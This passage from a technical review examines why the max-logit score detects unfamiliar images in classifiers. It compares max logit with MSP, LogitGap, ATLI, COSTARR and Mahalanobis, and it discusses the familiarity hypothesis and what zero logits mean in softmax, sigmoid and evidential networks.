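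Both the MSP and the max logit give false positives along the outlines of ordinary objects, but the max logit gives fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this is because one class's logit falls as the other's rises at a boundary, though they did not test this separately. Where road meets pavement, for example, the largest logit can stay about the same while the softmax probability drops to a half, as with the ambiguous dog.

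### How much came from better training

In the open-set experiments of Vaze and colleagues, better training improved detection much more than switching from the softmax probability to the max logit. They used six standard benchmarks, in which a network learns between 4 and 20 classes and then has to detect inputs from other classes. The published softmax baseline had an average AUROC of 79.0%. Longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing (training targets slightly below 100% certainty) raised the AUROC of the softmax score by about 14 points, to 92.8%. Switching to the max logit added fewer than two points, bringing it to 94.6%.

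The gain from the score was largest on CIFAR-10 with six known classes (90.1% to 93.6%) and smallest on TinyImageNet with twenty (82.7% to 83.0%). The explanation from similar classes doesn't fit this pattern very well. Vaze and colleagues give a different reason, that the softmax removes much of the information about the length of the feature vector, which tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images. The two explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably varies between networks.

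Vaze and colleagues computed the 0.95 correlation between accuracy and AUROC, mentioned earlier, from the MSP baseline and two versions of ARPL, not from the max logit. ARPL scores images by their distance from learned points representing "otherness". When they compared different architectures on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.88 on a set of hard unfamiliar classes and 0.63 on an easy set.

Their theoretical argument for the correlation is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated classifier would then have low confidence on a new class. But calibration describes only predictions on the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be confident about a class it wasn't trained on.

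When Vaze and colleagues trained the more elaborate ARPL variant with the same improvements as the plain classifier, its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's AUROC with the max logit. A comparison between detection methods is therefore hard to interpret if one of them also has a better classifier.

### What the other logits add

The max logit ignores all logits except the largest, so it avoids the damage that similar classes do to the MSP. However, two papers from 2025 report that the other logits contain useful information.

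#### The gap to the average

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits from largest to smallest and averages the distance from the top one to the next N − 1:

LogitGap = [1 / (N − 1)] × sum of (largest logit − j-th largest logit) for j = 2 to N

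The ranking depends on N. With N = 2, only the runner-up counts, and the ambiguous dog in the toy classifier scores 0 while the faint match scores 1.5, the same mistake the MSP makes. With all three classes, the dog scores 4.5 and the faint match 1.5, which is the right order. But Liang and colleagues found that the smallest logits of a large classifier mostly add noise, so they either set N to 20% of the classes or choose it automatically. To choose it automatically, they use at most 100 familiar images and imitate unfamiliar ones by blending the features of familiar images and adding noise.

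Their measurements with CLIP show why the gap between the largest logit and the others can help. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, so each logit measures how well a name fits. For ImageNet photographs, the largest logit averaged 30.8 and the others 17.3. For photographs of textures, the averages were 28.7 and 18.9. The average gap was therefore 13.5 for ImageNet and 9.8 for textures, a difference of 3.7, compared with 2.1 for the largest logit alone.

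Adding the same number to every logit changes neither LogitGap nor the MSP, so LogitGap's success is further evidence that the max logit's advantage over the MSP doesn't have to come from the overall level of the logits. It may come from giving less weight to the second-largest logit.

Liang and colleagues motivate LogitGap with two sets of logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.70. The example is a better argument for the max logit, because the largest logits differ clearly while the LogitGap scores are almost the same, at 1.540 and 1.543.

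The LogitGap paper also presents a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate can't exceed that of the softmax score if the softmax temperature, the number the logits are divided by before the softmax is applied, is above 2(K − 1). For a thousand classes, that is 1,998. The theorem doesn't follow from the proof, which needs a stricter condition and shows only that this condition implies a temperature above 2(K − 1), not the reverse. At very high temperatures, the softmax score ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap over all classes does, so the case for LogitGap has to rest on its test results.

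#### Choosing which logits to use

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, let the choice of logits depend on the network. They found that the 190th largest logit, for example, could separate familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the largest one, while the second largest often couldn't. Familiar images had higher values at some ranks and lower values at others, and the pattern differed between networks. Their score is

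ATLI = s₁ + (1 / |M|) × sum of (± sᵢ) over the ranks i in M

Here sᵢ is the i-th largest logit, standardised by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. M is now a set of selected ranks, not the largest logit, and |M| is the number of ranks in it. The sign is plus for ranks where familiar images tend to have higher values and minus where they tend to have lower values.

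The method needs unfamiliar examples to select the ranks and signs, so it generates them. Half are blends of two training images from different classes, and half are artificial feature vectors near the edge of the training data. For ImageNet, Shijo and colleagues kept the best 100 of the 999 ranks below the first. Using 1,000 training images for the setup worked almost as well as using 100,000.

#### Checking the gains

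The next table gives each score's average AUROC / FPR95, both in percent. FPR95 counts familiar images as the positive class, and lower is better. The LogitGap results use its automatic version for CLIP.

| Score | CLIP on ImageNet, 3 OOD sets | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 6 OOD sets | 6 ImageNet networks, 6 OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.1 / 78.8 | 89.8 / 37.2 | 82.1 / 58.3 |
| Max logit | 77.0 / 77.5 | 89.9 / 48.2 | 81.9 / 54.5 |
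| Energy score | 74.8 / 81.6 | 90.0 / 48.3 | 80.7 / 56.4 |
| LogitGap | 79.4 / 74.9 | 90.6 / 34.9 | not tested |
| ATLI | not tested | not tested | 86.9 / 47.8 |

On CLIP, LogitGap improves on the max logit by about 2.5 points in both FPR95 and AUROC. The closest competing method by FPR95 was GL-MCM (75.3%), a softmax score that also uses local parts of the image. The paper reports an average AUROC of 74.7% for GL-MCM, but its three individual results average 77.6%, so LogitGap's lead over it is smaller than it appears. On CIFAR-10, LogitGap's FPR95 is 13 points lower than the max logit's, mainly because the max logit does badly there, and 2.3 points lower than the MSP's.

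ATLI reduces the average FPR95 from 54.51% to 47.78%. This is a drop of 6.73 percentage points, or about 12% of the original rate, although it appears as a 6.73% reduction in the abstract. The drop ranges from 1 point on MobileNetV3 to nearly 12 points on EfficientNetV2. AUROC rises by 5 points.

ATLI's lead over other recent methods is much narrower. ViM, which combines logits with features, has an average AUROC only 0.2 points below ATLI's and is better than ATLI on four of the six networks. ATLI's advantage is clearer in FPR95, where it has the best result on five of the six. Both papers test their own authors' methods, so an independent comparison on the same networks would be more convincing.

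### Where the max logit stands now

The results in the table also differ from older findings on the three basic scores. The max logit has the second-highest average AUROC of the three in every column. Among the six ImageNet networks of Shijo and colleagues, the MSP has a higher AUROC than the max logit on five, although the max logit has the better FPR95 on five. The MSP is best by both measures for a ResNet-50d, the energy score is best by both for MobileNetV3, and the max logit has the lowest FPR95 for a Swin transformer. So competition between classes is a sign of unfamiliarity in some networks and misleading in others, and one can't tell which from the formula.

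In other recent comparisons, the differences between scores are also small compared with their error rates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 14 ImageNet networks on three unfamiliar datasets and found an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The max logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) were all above 60%. On one of those datasets, ImageNet-OOD, the max logit did slightly worse than the MSP with several networks.

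The max logit is still a common baseline. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes it among the baselines from OpenOOD, a standard framework for comparing detection methods, and Rozumnyi and colleagues include it among their 21 scores. New methods more often build on the energy score. *Catalyst* (2026), which rescales the energy score, cites its prevalence, simplicity and superior performance as reasons for choosing it. The averages from 2025 don't show that the energy score outperforms the max logit, although it may still be the better starting point for methods that modify the features.

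Raw logits also make it harder to set a threshold. Guarrera and colleagues found that typical values of the top logit differ between classes, so a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images overall rejects far more of some classes than of others. If the mix of classes changes after deployment, the rate of false alarms changes too. They address this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, which requires enough held-out images of every class.

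The MSP is still useful for catching the classifier's mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026) reports a trade-off noted in earlier work, that many scores which beat the MSP at detecting unfamiliar images are worse at separating the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. For example, the max logit accepts the ambiguous dog more readily than the faint match, which is right for deciding whether the image shows a known class. But the classifier has to guess between A and B, and will be wrong about half the time. If doubtful cases should go to a person, that image should be flagged, and its MSP of 0.50 is a better warning than its max logit of 3.

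## Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score low

In most tests so far, unfamiliar images scored lower on average than familiar ones. Ordinary training doesn't directly require this, because the network never sees the unfamiliar classes and the loss can't penalise it for giving them high logits. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, unfamiliar images score lower because they lack the features that the network has learned to detect.

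### Missing features and new features

When people choose the features by hand, a new class often stands out. Suppose a system distinguishes two species of iris, versicolor and virginica, by the lengths of their petals and sepals. A third species, setosa, has much shorter petals, so its measurements lie well away from those of the other two. One might expect a neural network to detect new objects in a similar way, because their feature vectors would be unlike any in the training data.

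The familiarity hypothesis says that the max logit score mainly works differently. The argument is easiest to follow if each feature is positive when a certain pattern appears in the image and zero otherwise.

1. Training produces features for patterns that help to distinguish the known classes.
2. Each class gives positive weights to the patterns typical of it, and its logit is the weighted sum.
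3. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer of the positively weighted features respond.
4. The sums shrink for all the known classes, and the largest logit shrinks with them.

A low score would then result from the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The toy classifier from the first section gives 0 to any image in which none of its three features responds, whether it shows a blank wall or a detailed submarine.

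If this explanation is right, a familiar object should also score low when something hides part of it. Suppose an obstacle reduces the features of the clear A image from (4, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0.5). Its largest logit falls from 7 to 1, the same as for the unfamiliar image that faintly matches A. An image that contains both a known and a new object can score high, because all the known object's features are present.

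### Longer feature vectors for known classes

In a classifier without biases, the logit for class k is a product of three numbers:

logit for class k = length of w_k × length of z × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine measures how well the two directions agree, and is 1 when they are the same. In the toy classifier, the feature vector of the unfamiliar image with the faint match is closer in direction to class A than the clear image's is (a cosine of 0.82 against 0.70). The unfamiliar image scores 1 and the clear image scores 7 because the unfamiliar image's feature vector is much shorter (a length of 0.5 against 4.1).

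Vaze and colleagues trained a small network without biases in its last layer on six CIFAR-10 classes and regularly measured the lengths of the feature vectors for test images from all ten. At the start, the vectors of known and unknown classes were about the same length. During training, the vectors of the known classes grew substantially more than those of the unknown classes.

They explain this by the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

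loss = log(sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j) − logit of the correct class

In the toy classifier, an image with the feature vector (1, 0, 0) gets the logits 2, −1 and −1. If the correct label is A, the loss is 0.09, and doubling the length of the vector reduces the loss to 0.005. If the correct label is B, the loss is 3.1. Doubling the length then raises the loss to 6.0, halving it lowers the loss to 1.9, and a vector of zeros would lower the loss to 1.1. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening the vectors of images that the network classifies correctly and shortening those of images that it gets wrong.

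Vaze and colleagues expect the network to treat images from new classes like these difficult training images. This is a plausible guess, but the loss has no term for new classes, so it doesn't guarantee short feature vectors for them. Their evidence is the gap they measured. They also found that the length of the feature vector worked remarkably well as a score on its own.

"The Familiarity Hypothesis" reports how many features exceeded various thresholds in a different network, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes had about 10 features above 1 on average, while images from the four new classes had about 6. The new classes had fewer features above every threshold except the lowest. Their vectors were therefore shorter because fewer features responded strongly.

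### What happens when the object is blurred

These counts don't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To test this, the proponents used PASCAL VOC photographs with each object outlined. They discarded photographs with several objects, which left only 3,794, and added about 295,000 from matching ImageNet classes. They trained the classifier on eight classes, including aeroplane, dog and train, and held out seven others, including bus, cat and sofa, as new classes.

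They then made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. If blurring lowered a feature's average value for a class, they called it a presence feature for that class, and if blurring raised it, an absence feature. They treated average changes of less than 0.02 as neutral. Presence and absence features can each have a positive or a negative weight for the class, which gives four types.

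The last column of the table is for one unfamiliar image, the one with the lowest max logit. A feature's contribution to the logit is its value times its weight. For each feature, the contribution in this image was subtracted from the average contribution over known images of the class. A positive number means that features of that type lowered the logit.

| Type of feature | Value when the object is blurred | Weight | Effect of blurring on the logit | Reduction in the lowest-scoring image |
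|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | raises it | 0.130 |

Positive presence features account for about 83% of the total reduction of 7.5. They also explain nearly all the variation in the score across all 857 unfamiliar images. In the unfamiliar images with the highest max logits, these features contribute more than in an average known image. These images resemble the unfamiliar image with the strong match in the toy classifier.

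The breakdown supports the hypothesis through how the total reduction in the logit divides, not through its size, which was certain to be large because the image was chosen for its low score. The label for the second type, negative absence features, is open to dispute. Such a feature lowers the logit when it is more active than usual for the class, so it responds to something in the image that is unusual for that class. The proponents count this as a loss of familiarity because the feature is normally less active. It could equally be called the detection of something unexpected, and it accounts for about 15% of the reduction.

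Blurring also doesn't fully test which features belong to the object. It leaves the outline intact, so a feature that responds only to the object's shape may count as neutral.

### Three predictions

The proponents derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

#### Max logit against Mahalanobis distance

The first prediction was that the max logit would do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the average of each known class:

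squared distance to class k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary, individually and together. The score is the distance to the nearest class, and a larger score means a less familiar input. If the features vary independently, the distance is calculated by taking the difference between the input and the class average for each feature, dividing it by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the result and adding up the squares. A feature's influence on the score therefore depends on how much it varies, not on its relevance to the class. The logit instead uses weights that the classifier has learned separately for each class.

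The table gives AUROCs in percent. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. The classes in the hard set are more similar to the thousand known classes than those in the easy set.

| Known classes | New classes | Max logit | Mahalanobis | MSP | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 4 | 88.3 | 59.7 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.7 | 54.0 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| 6 from ImageNette | 4 | 81.4 | 45.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
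| 1,000 from ImageNet | 1,000, easy | 81.8 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet | 1,000, hard | 73.2 | 51.5 | 71.8 | 73.3 |

The Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on three of the five tests and slightly worse on ImageNette. The differences between the other scores are small compared with the variation in their AUROCs across random choices of known classes, which had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points.

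DICE removes 90% of the weights in the last layer, including all the negative ones, and then computes the energy score. It did about as well as the max logit on ImageNet, which fits the finding that most of the signal comes from positively weighted features.

#### Hiding familiar objects

The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. The proponents compared the blurred PASCAL photographs of known classes with unblurred photographs of new classes. The AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, and the 95% confidence intervals (64.2 to 70.0 and 50.9 to 57.1) don't overlap.

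The change is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the classifier was already poor at detecting new classes before the blurring. Besides hiding the object, blurring creates a kind of image that the network rarely or never saw in training, and many other explanations of the score would also predict a drop. Covering part of the object with another familiar object would have been a more specific test.

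#### Training on extra classes

The third prediction was that more varied training would produce more informative features and so improve detection. The proponents chose ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they used the largest logit among only the ten known classes as the score. The average AUROC over five random choices of classes rose from 75.7% to 88.6% with the extra training classes.

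The average feature value also rose from 0.34 to 0.51, and many features became more specialised. A feature counted as active if it exceeded the 60th percentile of all values. In the network trained on ten classes, every feature was active in at least 20% of the test images of known classes, whereas the larger network had five features active in at most 2%. Images from new classes still activated fewer features than images from known ones.

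However, the 80 extra classes also serve as negative examples for the ten known classes. Training on an image of an extra class pushes the ten known logits down relative to the logit of the image's own class. CIFAR-100 has several kinds of trees and fish, so some extra classes are likely to resemble the new ones, and the network may have learned to give such images low logits for the known classes. Keeping the larger network's features and retraining only the last layer on the ten known classes would have separated this effect from the effect of better features.

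### Drift towards a constant output

The feature vector comes from the last of many layers before the logits. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied how the signal changes through those layers. They found that a network's outputs often move towards one constant value as its inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each would get 10%.

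Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the constant. Across eight image and text datasets, the outputs tended to be closer to the constant when the test set was easier to distinguish.

Kang and colleagues argue that each layer responds strongly only to certain directions in its input. In the toy classifier, the feature vector (4, 4, 4) is longer than that of the clear image of an A (6.9 against 4.1), but its three logits are all 2 × 4 − 4 − 4 = 0. When they rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, less and less of the signal lay in the directions to which the next layer responds strongly. The signal shrank in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. The output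 computed from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant solution.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became more unusual. This growth contradicts the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero. The constant solution requires high uncertainty because it ignores the input and has to allow for the whole range of answers. For a classifier, the constant solution fixes the probabilities but not the overall level of the logits.

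This drift can help make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action on CIFAR-10: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for declining. As they added noise, the network's predictions approached these values and it declined more often. A standard classifier almost never declined in their tests, because declining is never the correct label in its training data.

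This evidence is indirect for new classes, because most of the tests kept the same classes and changed the conditions, for example by replacing photographs with sketches. The closest test used new subclasses of the known classes. The result on Amazon product reviews is weaker evidence than the others. To increase the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, but misclassified inputs tend to have less confident outputs anyway.

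They also report exceptions. When they altered digits specifically to mislead the network, the feature vectors became longer and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and gave them to a network that predicts age. Predicted ages rose with the noise, possibly because the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

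Kang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem for simplified deep networks with two classes. If such a network is sufficiently deep and wide, each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction in its input. If an unfamiliar input's representation at any layer has little component along that direction, the final output will be small. They hypothesize, but don't prove, that unfamiliar inputs have such representations because training never adapted the network to them.

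### A formal model of familiar features

*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of images. In this model, a familiar image contains main features of its own class, minor features of other classes and noise. For instance, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. An unfamiliar image contains only minor features and noise. The total strength of a main feature is at least 1 and that of a minor feature at most 0.4.

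If the network responds equally to all the main features, familiar images must have higher max logits than unfamiliar ones. But this conclusion largely follows from the model's assumption that unfamiliar images have no strong familiar features. Consistent with the model, Lei and colleagues found lower average max logits on six unfamiliar datasets. However, they also found some unfamiliar images with unexpectedly high max logits, which the model does not explain.

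The model is more informative about mistakes on familiar images. In it, each class has two main features, and a single network trained in the usual way learns only one of them. Let μ be the share of training images that show both features. Half of the others lack the feature the network learned, which is the model's equivalent of hiding part of an object. The network therefore wrongly flags at most about (1 − μ)/2 of familiar images, or 10% if μ is 0.8.

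In the model, a network trained to imitate the combined output of several networks learns both features and has an error close to zero. In practice, combining networks can help much less. When Vaze and colleagues combined five networks on TinyImageNet, without training another to imitate them, the AUROC rose only from 83.0% to 84.0%.

### Information that the weights suppress

If the max logit mainly reflects missing features, we should be able to improve it by also using features that are unexpectedly present. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this. Its attenuation hypothesis is that many features get weights close to zero for a given class because they are useful only for other classes. These small weights help classification but discard information about whether the image is unfamiliar.

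Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth feature with a weight of zero for class A. An image with the features (3, 0, 0, 4) would get the same logit for A as one with (3, 0, 0, 0), namely 6, even though its features are much less like those of a typical A. If the average features for A are (4, 0.5, 0.5, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.59 with the first image's features and 0.98 with the second's.

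Rabinowitz and colleagues give an example from a network called Hiera-H, in which familiar images of one ImageNet class had an average logit of 8.96. The most confident unfamiliar images that the network assigned to this class averaged 8.14, although their feature vectors looked quite different. The COSTARR score separated the two groups more clearly, with averages of 0.65 and 0.37. These are hand-picked cases in which the max logit does badly, so they don't show how common the problem is.

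COSTARR multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class and appends the results to the original feature vector. It then computes the cosine similarity between this combined vector and the average combined vector for that class. The score is this similarity multiplied by the largest logit, after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The next table shows results on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images whose creators took care to exclude ImageNet classes. The measure is the area under the open-set classification rate curve, in percent, rather than the AUROC. This curve plots the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unfamiliar images that it accepts. Two rows show versions of COSTARR that use only the cosine for one of the method's two lists.

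| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 62.5 | 73.5 | 70.6 |
| MSP | 66.4 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| PostMax | 62.4 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Cosine, weighted features only | 36.5 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| Cosine, unweighted features only | 68.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| COSTARR | 69.9 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

COSTARR beats the max logit by 5 to 11 points. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which is higher for scores that also detect the classifier's mistakes, and the max logit is relatively poor at this. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that COSTARR also had a significantly better AUROC overall.

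The two partial versions support the attenuation hypothesis better on some networks than on others. On ResNet-50, the weighted features alone do very badly and the unweighted ones do well, as one would expect if the weights had removed important information. These versions also use the cosine to choose the class, though, so the poor result may partly reflect wrong classifications. On Hiera-H, the weighted features alone score 80.7, ten points above the max logit and half a point below COSTARR. The suppressed features are still suppressed in this version, so most of the gain must come from comparing the pattern of contributions with the class average instead of adding the contributions up.

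#### Are the vectors really shorter?

The explanation based on the length of the feature vector conflicts with an observation behind PostMax, an earlier method. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, PostMax divides the largest logit by this length because its developers had observed longer vectors for unfamiliar images. Vaze and colleagues had observed shorter vectors for such images.

Dividing by the length would hurt the toy classifier, because the faint match would score 2.0 and the clear image of an A only 1.7. Yet PostMax beat the max logit by this measure in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested, all except ResNet-50 on NINCO. Short feature vectors are therefore unlikely to be the main signal in those networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern holds in general, and note that in Vaze and colleagues' experiment,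 too, some known classes had shorter vectors than the unknown images.

This doesn't refute the familiarity hypothesis itself, which depends on how many features with positive weights respond. An unfamiliar image can have a long feature vector and still have a low max logit if its strong features have small or negative weights, or if their contributions cancel out, as in the (4, 4, 4) example.

#### A second look at the Mahalanobis result

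Differences in the length of feature vectors may also explain some of the Mahalanobis distance's poor results. If a familiar image has all the usual features of its class at twice the usual strength, its logit doubles, but it can also end up far from the class average. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant, normalises the feature vectors before measuring the distance. If this fixes the problem, the original failure was due more to vector length than to irrelevant features, and the first prediction is weaker support for the familiarity hypothesis.

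Results for the partial versions of COSTARR support the same conclusion. The cosine for unweighted features ignores vector length and uses no learned class weights, but it beat the max logit on all three networks and all four unfamiliar datasets for which Rabinowitz and colleagues report it. Familiar features still raise the cosine, because features that are strong in the class average count most. But strong features that are unusual for the class lower the cosine, whereas they lower the max logit only when their weights are negative.

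## What a zero output means

With the toy classifier's weights, a largest logit of exactly zero means "no evidence for any known class", because an image in which no feature responds gets that output. But another softmax network can give the same probabilities for every image and have a different zero point, and zero has other meanings in other kinds of output layer.

### An offset that leaves the loss unchanged

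Adding a number c to every logit of an image raises the max logit by c but does not change the probabilities or the cross-entropy loss, because the factor exp(c) cancels in the softmax.

If c is the same for every image, only the threshold has to change. But c can also vary from image to image. Adding the same vector u to every class's weight vector adds u · z to every logit, and u · z depends on the image's features. The table compares the original toy classifier with two others, one with 2 added to every weight and one with 2 subtracted.

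| Image | Feature vector z | Largest probability | Max logit, original | Max logit, weights + 2 | Max logit, weights − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image of an A | (4, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 7 | 17 | −3 |
| No feature responds | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features respond equally | (4, 4, 4) | 0.33 | 0 | 24 | −24 |

All three classifiers give identical probabilities, so they have the same loss on any training set, but only the original gives the clear image the highest score. Adding 2 gives the highest score to the image that could equally well be an A, a B or a C, and subtracting 2 gives it to the image with no active features. The softmax loss alone therefore can't explain why the max logit works.

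### Why the weights sum to about zero

The way people usually train networks removes most of this freedom. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, started with weights near zero and applied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, throughout training, so the weights for each feature summed almost exactly to zero across the classes. Their analysis of positively and negatively weighted features relied on this, because the signs would otherwise be arbitrary. For example, adding 2 to the toy classifier's weights makes them all positive.

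The sum stays near zero because of the gradient of the loss. For one training image, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The probabilities add up to 1, so the slopes add up to zero. Gradient descent changes each class's weight for a feature in proportion to the slope times the feature's value, so the increases for some classes balance the decreases for others. The sum therefore keeps its initial value, except that weight decay shrinks it. Optimisers such as Adam preserve this balance only approximately, because they scale the step for each weight separately. Weight decay also favours the centred version directly. In the toy classifier, the squares of its nine weights add up to 18, compared with 54 for either shifted version.

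If the weights for every feature sum to zero across the classes, and the biases do too, the logits of any image sum to zero. The largest logit can't be negative, because it is at least as large as their average, which is zero. It equals zero only when all the logits are zero, because a negative logit would require a positive one. A score of zero then means the network gives every known class the same probability. This can happen because no feature responds or because the evidence for different classes cancels out, as in the image with the features (4, 4, 4).

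In such a network, the max logit also equals the largest logit minus the mean logit. LogitGap over all K classes equals the max logit times K/(K − 1), so the two scores rank images identically.

Zero is the lowest possible score here, but an unfamiliar image can score well above it even when its logits are only noise, especially if the classifier has many classes. If the logits were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest would average about 1.5 with ten classes and 3.2 with a thousand.

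### When only the biases remain

If an image activates no features, w_k · z is zero for every class and each logit equals that class's bias. All such images therefore get the same predicted class and the same score, which is the largest bias, so no threshold on the score can separate them.

The biases can reflect how common the classes were in training. Suppose 80% of the training images show an A and 10% each show a B or a C. If the toy classifier gives these probabilities when no feature is active, and its logits sum to zero, then its biases are about 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69. An image with no active features then scores 1.39, and the network labels it an A.

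With these biases, an image that faintly matches B and has the features (0, 0.5, 0) gets the logits 0.89, 0.31 and −1.19. It scores lower than the image without active features, even though it has more in common with a known class. The network also labels it an A, because the evidence for B is too weak to overcome the bias towards A.

A feature vector of exact zeros is an extreme case, because real classifiers often have hundreds or thousands of features, and some will usually be nonzero for any image. In a ViT, the normalisation before the last layer also rescales the features to a standard spread, which prevents them from all shrinking to zero.

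### Sigmoid and rectified outputs

In a sigmoid classifier, a logit of zero always corresponds to a probability of one half for that class. Adding 1 to every logit would raise all the probabilities and change the loss, so training determines the overall level of the logits.

Most classes are absent from most photographs, so most logits should be negative. If a class appears in 5% of the training photographs, the best prediction that ignores the image is 5%, which corresponds to a logit of log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. The largest logit for a photograph with no familiar objects should therefore be well below zero. A score of zero is fairly high, because it means the network gives some known class a 50% chance of being present. A useful threshold could be negative for the multi-label networks on which the max logit made its largest gains.

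A rectifier after the last layer replaces every negative logit with zero. In a softmax network whose logits sum to zero, this leaves the largest logit unchanged, because it can't be negative. In a sigmoid network, every logit can be negative, so the rectifier could remove the differences that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose all familiar photographs had a largest logit of −1 and all unfamiliar ones −4. The raw scores would separate them perfectly, but after the rectifier every photograph would score zero and the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5.

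### Zero evidence as ignorance

Evidential networks are designed so that zero means ignorance. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a rectifier and interpreted the output for each class as an amount of evidence, e_k. They then calculated the uncertainty as

u = K / S, where S = sum of (e_k + 1) over all K classes

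The numbers e_k + 1, where e_k is the evidence for class k, are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are. If all the evidence is zero, every set is equally plausible and the uncertainty u is 1, which corresponds to "I do not know". With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the parameters sum to S = 50 and u is 0.2.

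In this design, adding the same amount to every output changes the uncertainty. With three classes, evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) both give expected class probabilities of one third, but the uncertainty is 1 for the first and 0.17 for the second. The uncertainty depends on the total evidence, not on the largest output as the max logit does, so evidence of (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) both give an uncertainty of one third.

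The training loss includes a penalty that pulls evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues increased this penalty gradually over the first ten epochs so that the network wouldn't settle on total uncertainty too early. When they rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees, often with high probability, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. This is encouraging, but the penalty applies only to training images, so it doesn't guarantee zero evidence for new classes.

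#### Training images stuck at zero

Zero evidence can also mean that the network has failed to learn a known class. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, showed that a training image with zero evidence for every class has no effect on the network's weights. A rectifier is flat for negative inputs, so a small change in a negative logit doesn't change the evidence or the loss, and the gradient is zero whatever the image's label.

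In an experiment with only four images of handwritten digits, an evidential network learned two of them, but its evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there, so its accuracy remained at 50%. An ordinary softmax network learned all four within a few iterations. With more training data, updates from other images could raise the evidence for a stuck image above zero, because the network uses the same weights for every image, but this isn't guaranteed.

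Evidential networks can also replace the rectifier with a smoother function, such as softplus, log(1 + exp(logit)), or the exponential, exp(logit). With these functions, the evidence approaches zero only for very negative logits. The table compares the outputs of all three functions at a logit of zero and gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and the detection score was the uncertainty.

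| Function | Evidence at a logit of 0 | Uncertainty if all logits are 0 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC against SVHN (%) |
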